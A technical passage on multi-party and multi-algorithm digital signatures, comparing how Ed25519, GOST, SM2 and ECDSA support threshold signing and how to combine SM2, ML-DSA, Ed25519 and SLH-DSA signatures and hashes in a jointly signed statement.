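How easily a group can sign jointly with these older schemes depends on the last step of signing. Let s be the private key, r the nonce, h the hash of the message, c the Schnorr challenge, and u a public number that the signer computes from g^r (in SM2, from the message as well).

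| Scheme | Last step | Can partial signatures simply be added? |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | r + cs | Yes |
| GOST R 34.10-2012 | us + rh | Yes |
| SM2 | (r − us) / (1 + s) | No |
| ECDSA | (h + us) / r | No |

The Russian formula only adds multiples of the two secrets, so a FROST-like version is possible in outline. A specialist would have to check that it resists the parallel-session attacks that FROST needs a second nonce to prevent. SM2 divides by a secret. If the parties share w = 1/(1 + s) instead of s, the last step becomes w(r + u) − u, but they still have to multiply w and r, two secrets that no one may see, and this takes extra rounds. Chinese researchers have published SM2 protocols for two parties and for larger groups, and researchers have submitted several for ECDSA in response to NIST's call.

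### Carrying two kinds of signature

Suppose G2's country accepts only SM2 and the other four parties prefer ML-DSA. With a list of signatures, G2 can sign the same bytes with SM2 while the others use ML-DSA. The COSE format allows this. Readers in G2's country may still want all the signatures in SM2. Each party would then need two key pairs and have to sign twice.

The statement's own hashes need the same treatment. China's standard hash function is SM3 and Russia's is Streebog. If the model line contains only a SHA-256 hash, a reader who checks an SM2 signature still relies on SHA-256 to identify the model. The parties can add a second hash to each line.

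The founding document has to specify whether a reader must check both signatures or may choose one. If a reader in G2's country checks only the SM2 signatures, anyone who breaks SM2 can deceive that reader. If the rule requires both, a forger has to break both algorithms, but every reader needs software for both. The rule line should also name the required algorithms. Otherwise, someone who can forge only Ed25519 signatures could publish a statement with no ML-DSA signatures, and a poorly written program might accept it.

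Requiring both can also protect against unexpected mathematical flaws, as CIRG recommends. Adding Ed25519 to a list of five ML-DSA-87 signatures takes only 480 bytes, including keys. It would help if someone found a flaw in ML-DSA or its software, but much less if 256-bit curves are already weak. SLH-DSA is a sounder choice to pair with ML-DSA because it depends on neither curves nor lattices, though it brings the total to about 75 kilobytes.

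A threshold scheme makes this harder because the five parties would need a separate group key for each algorithm, with its own key ceremony, shares and signing session. They would also need a reviewed threshold protocol for every algorithm on the list.
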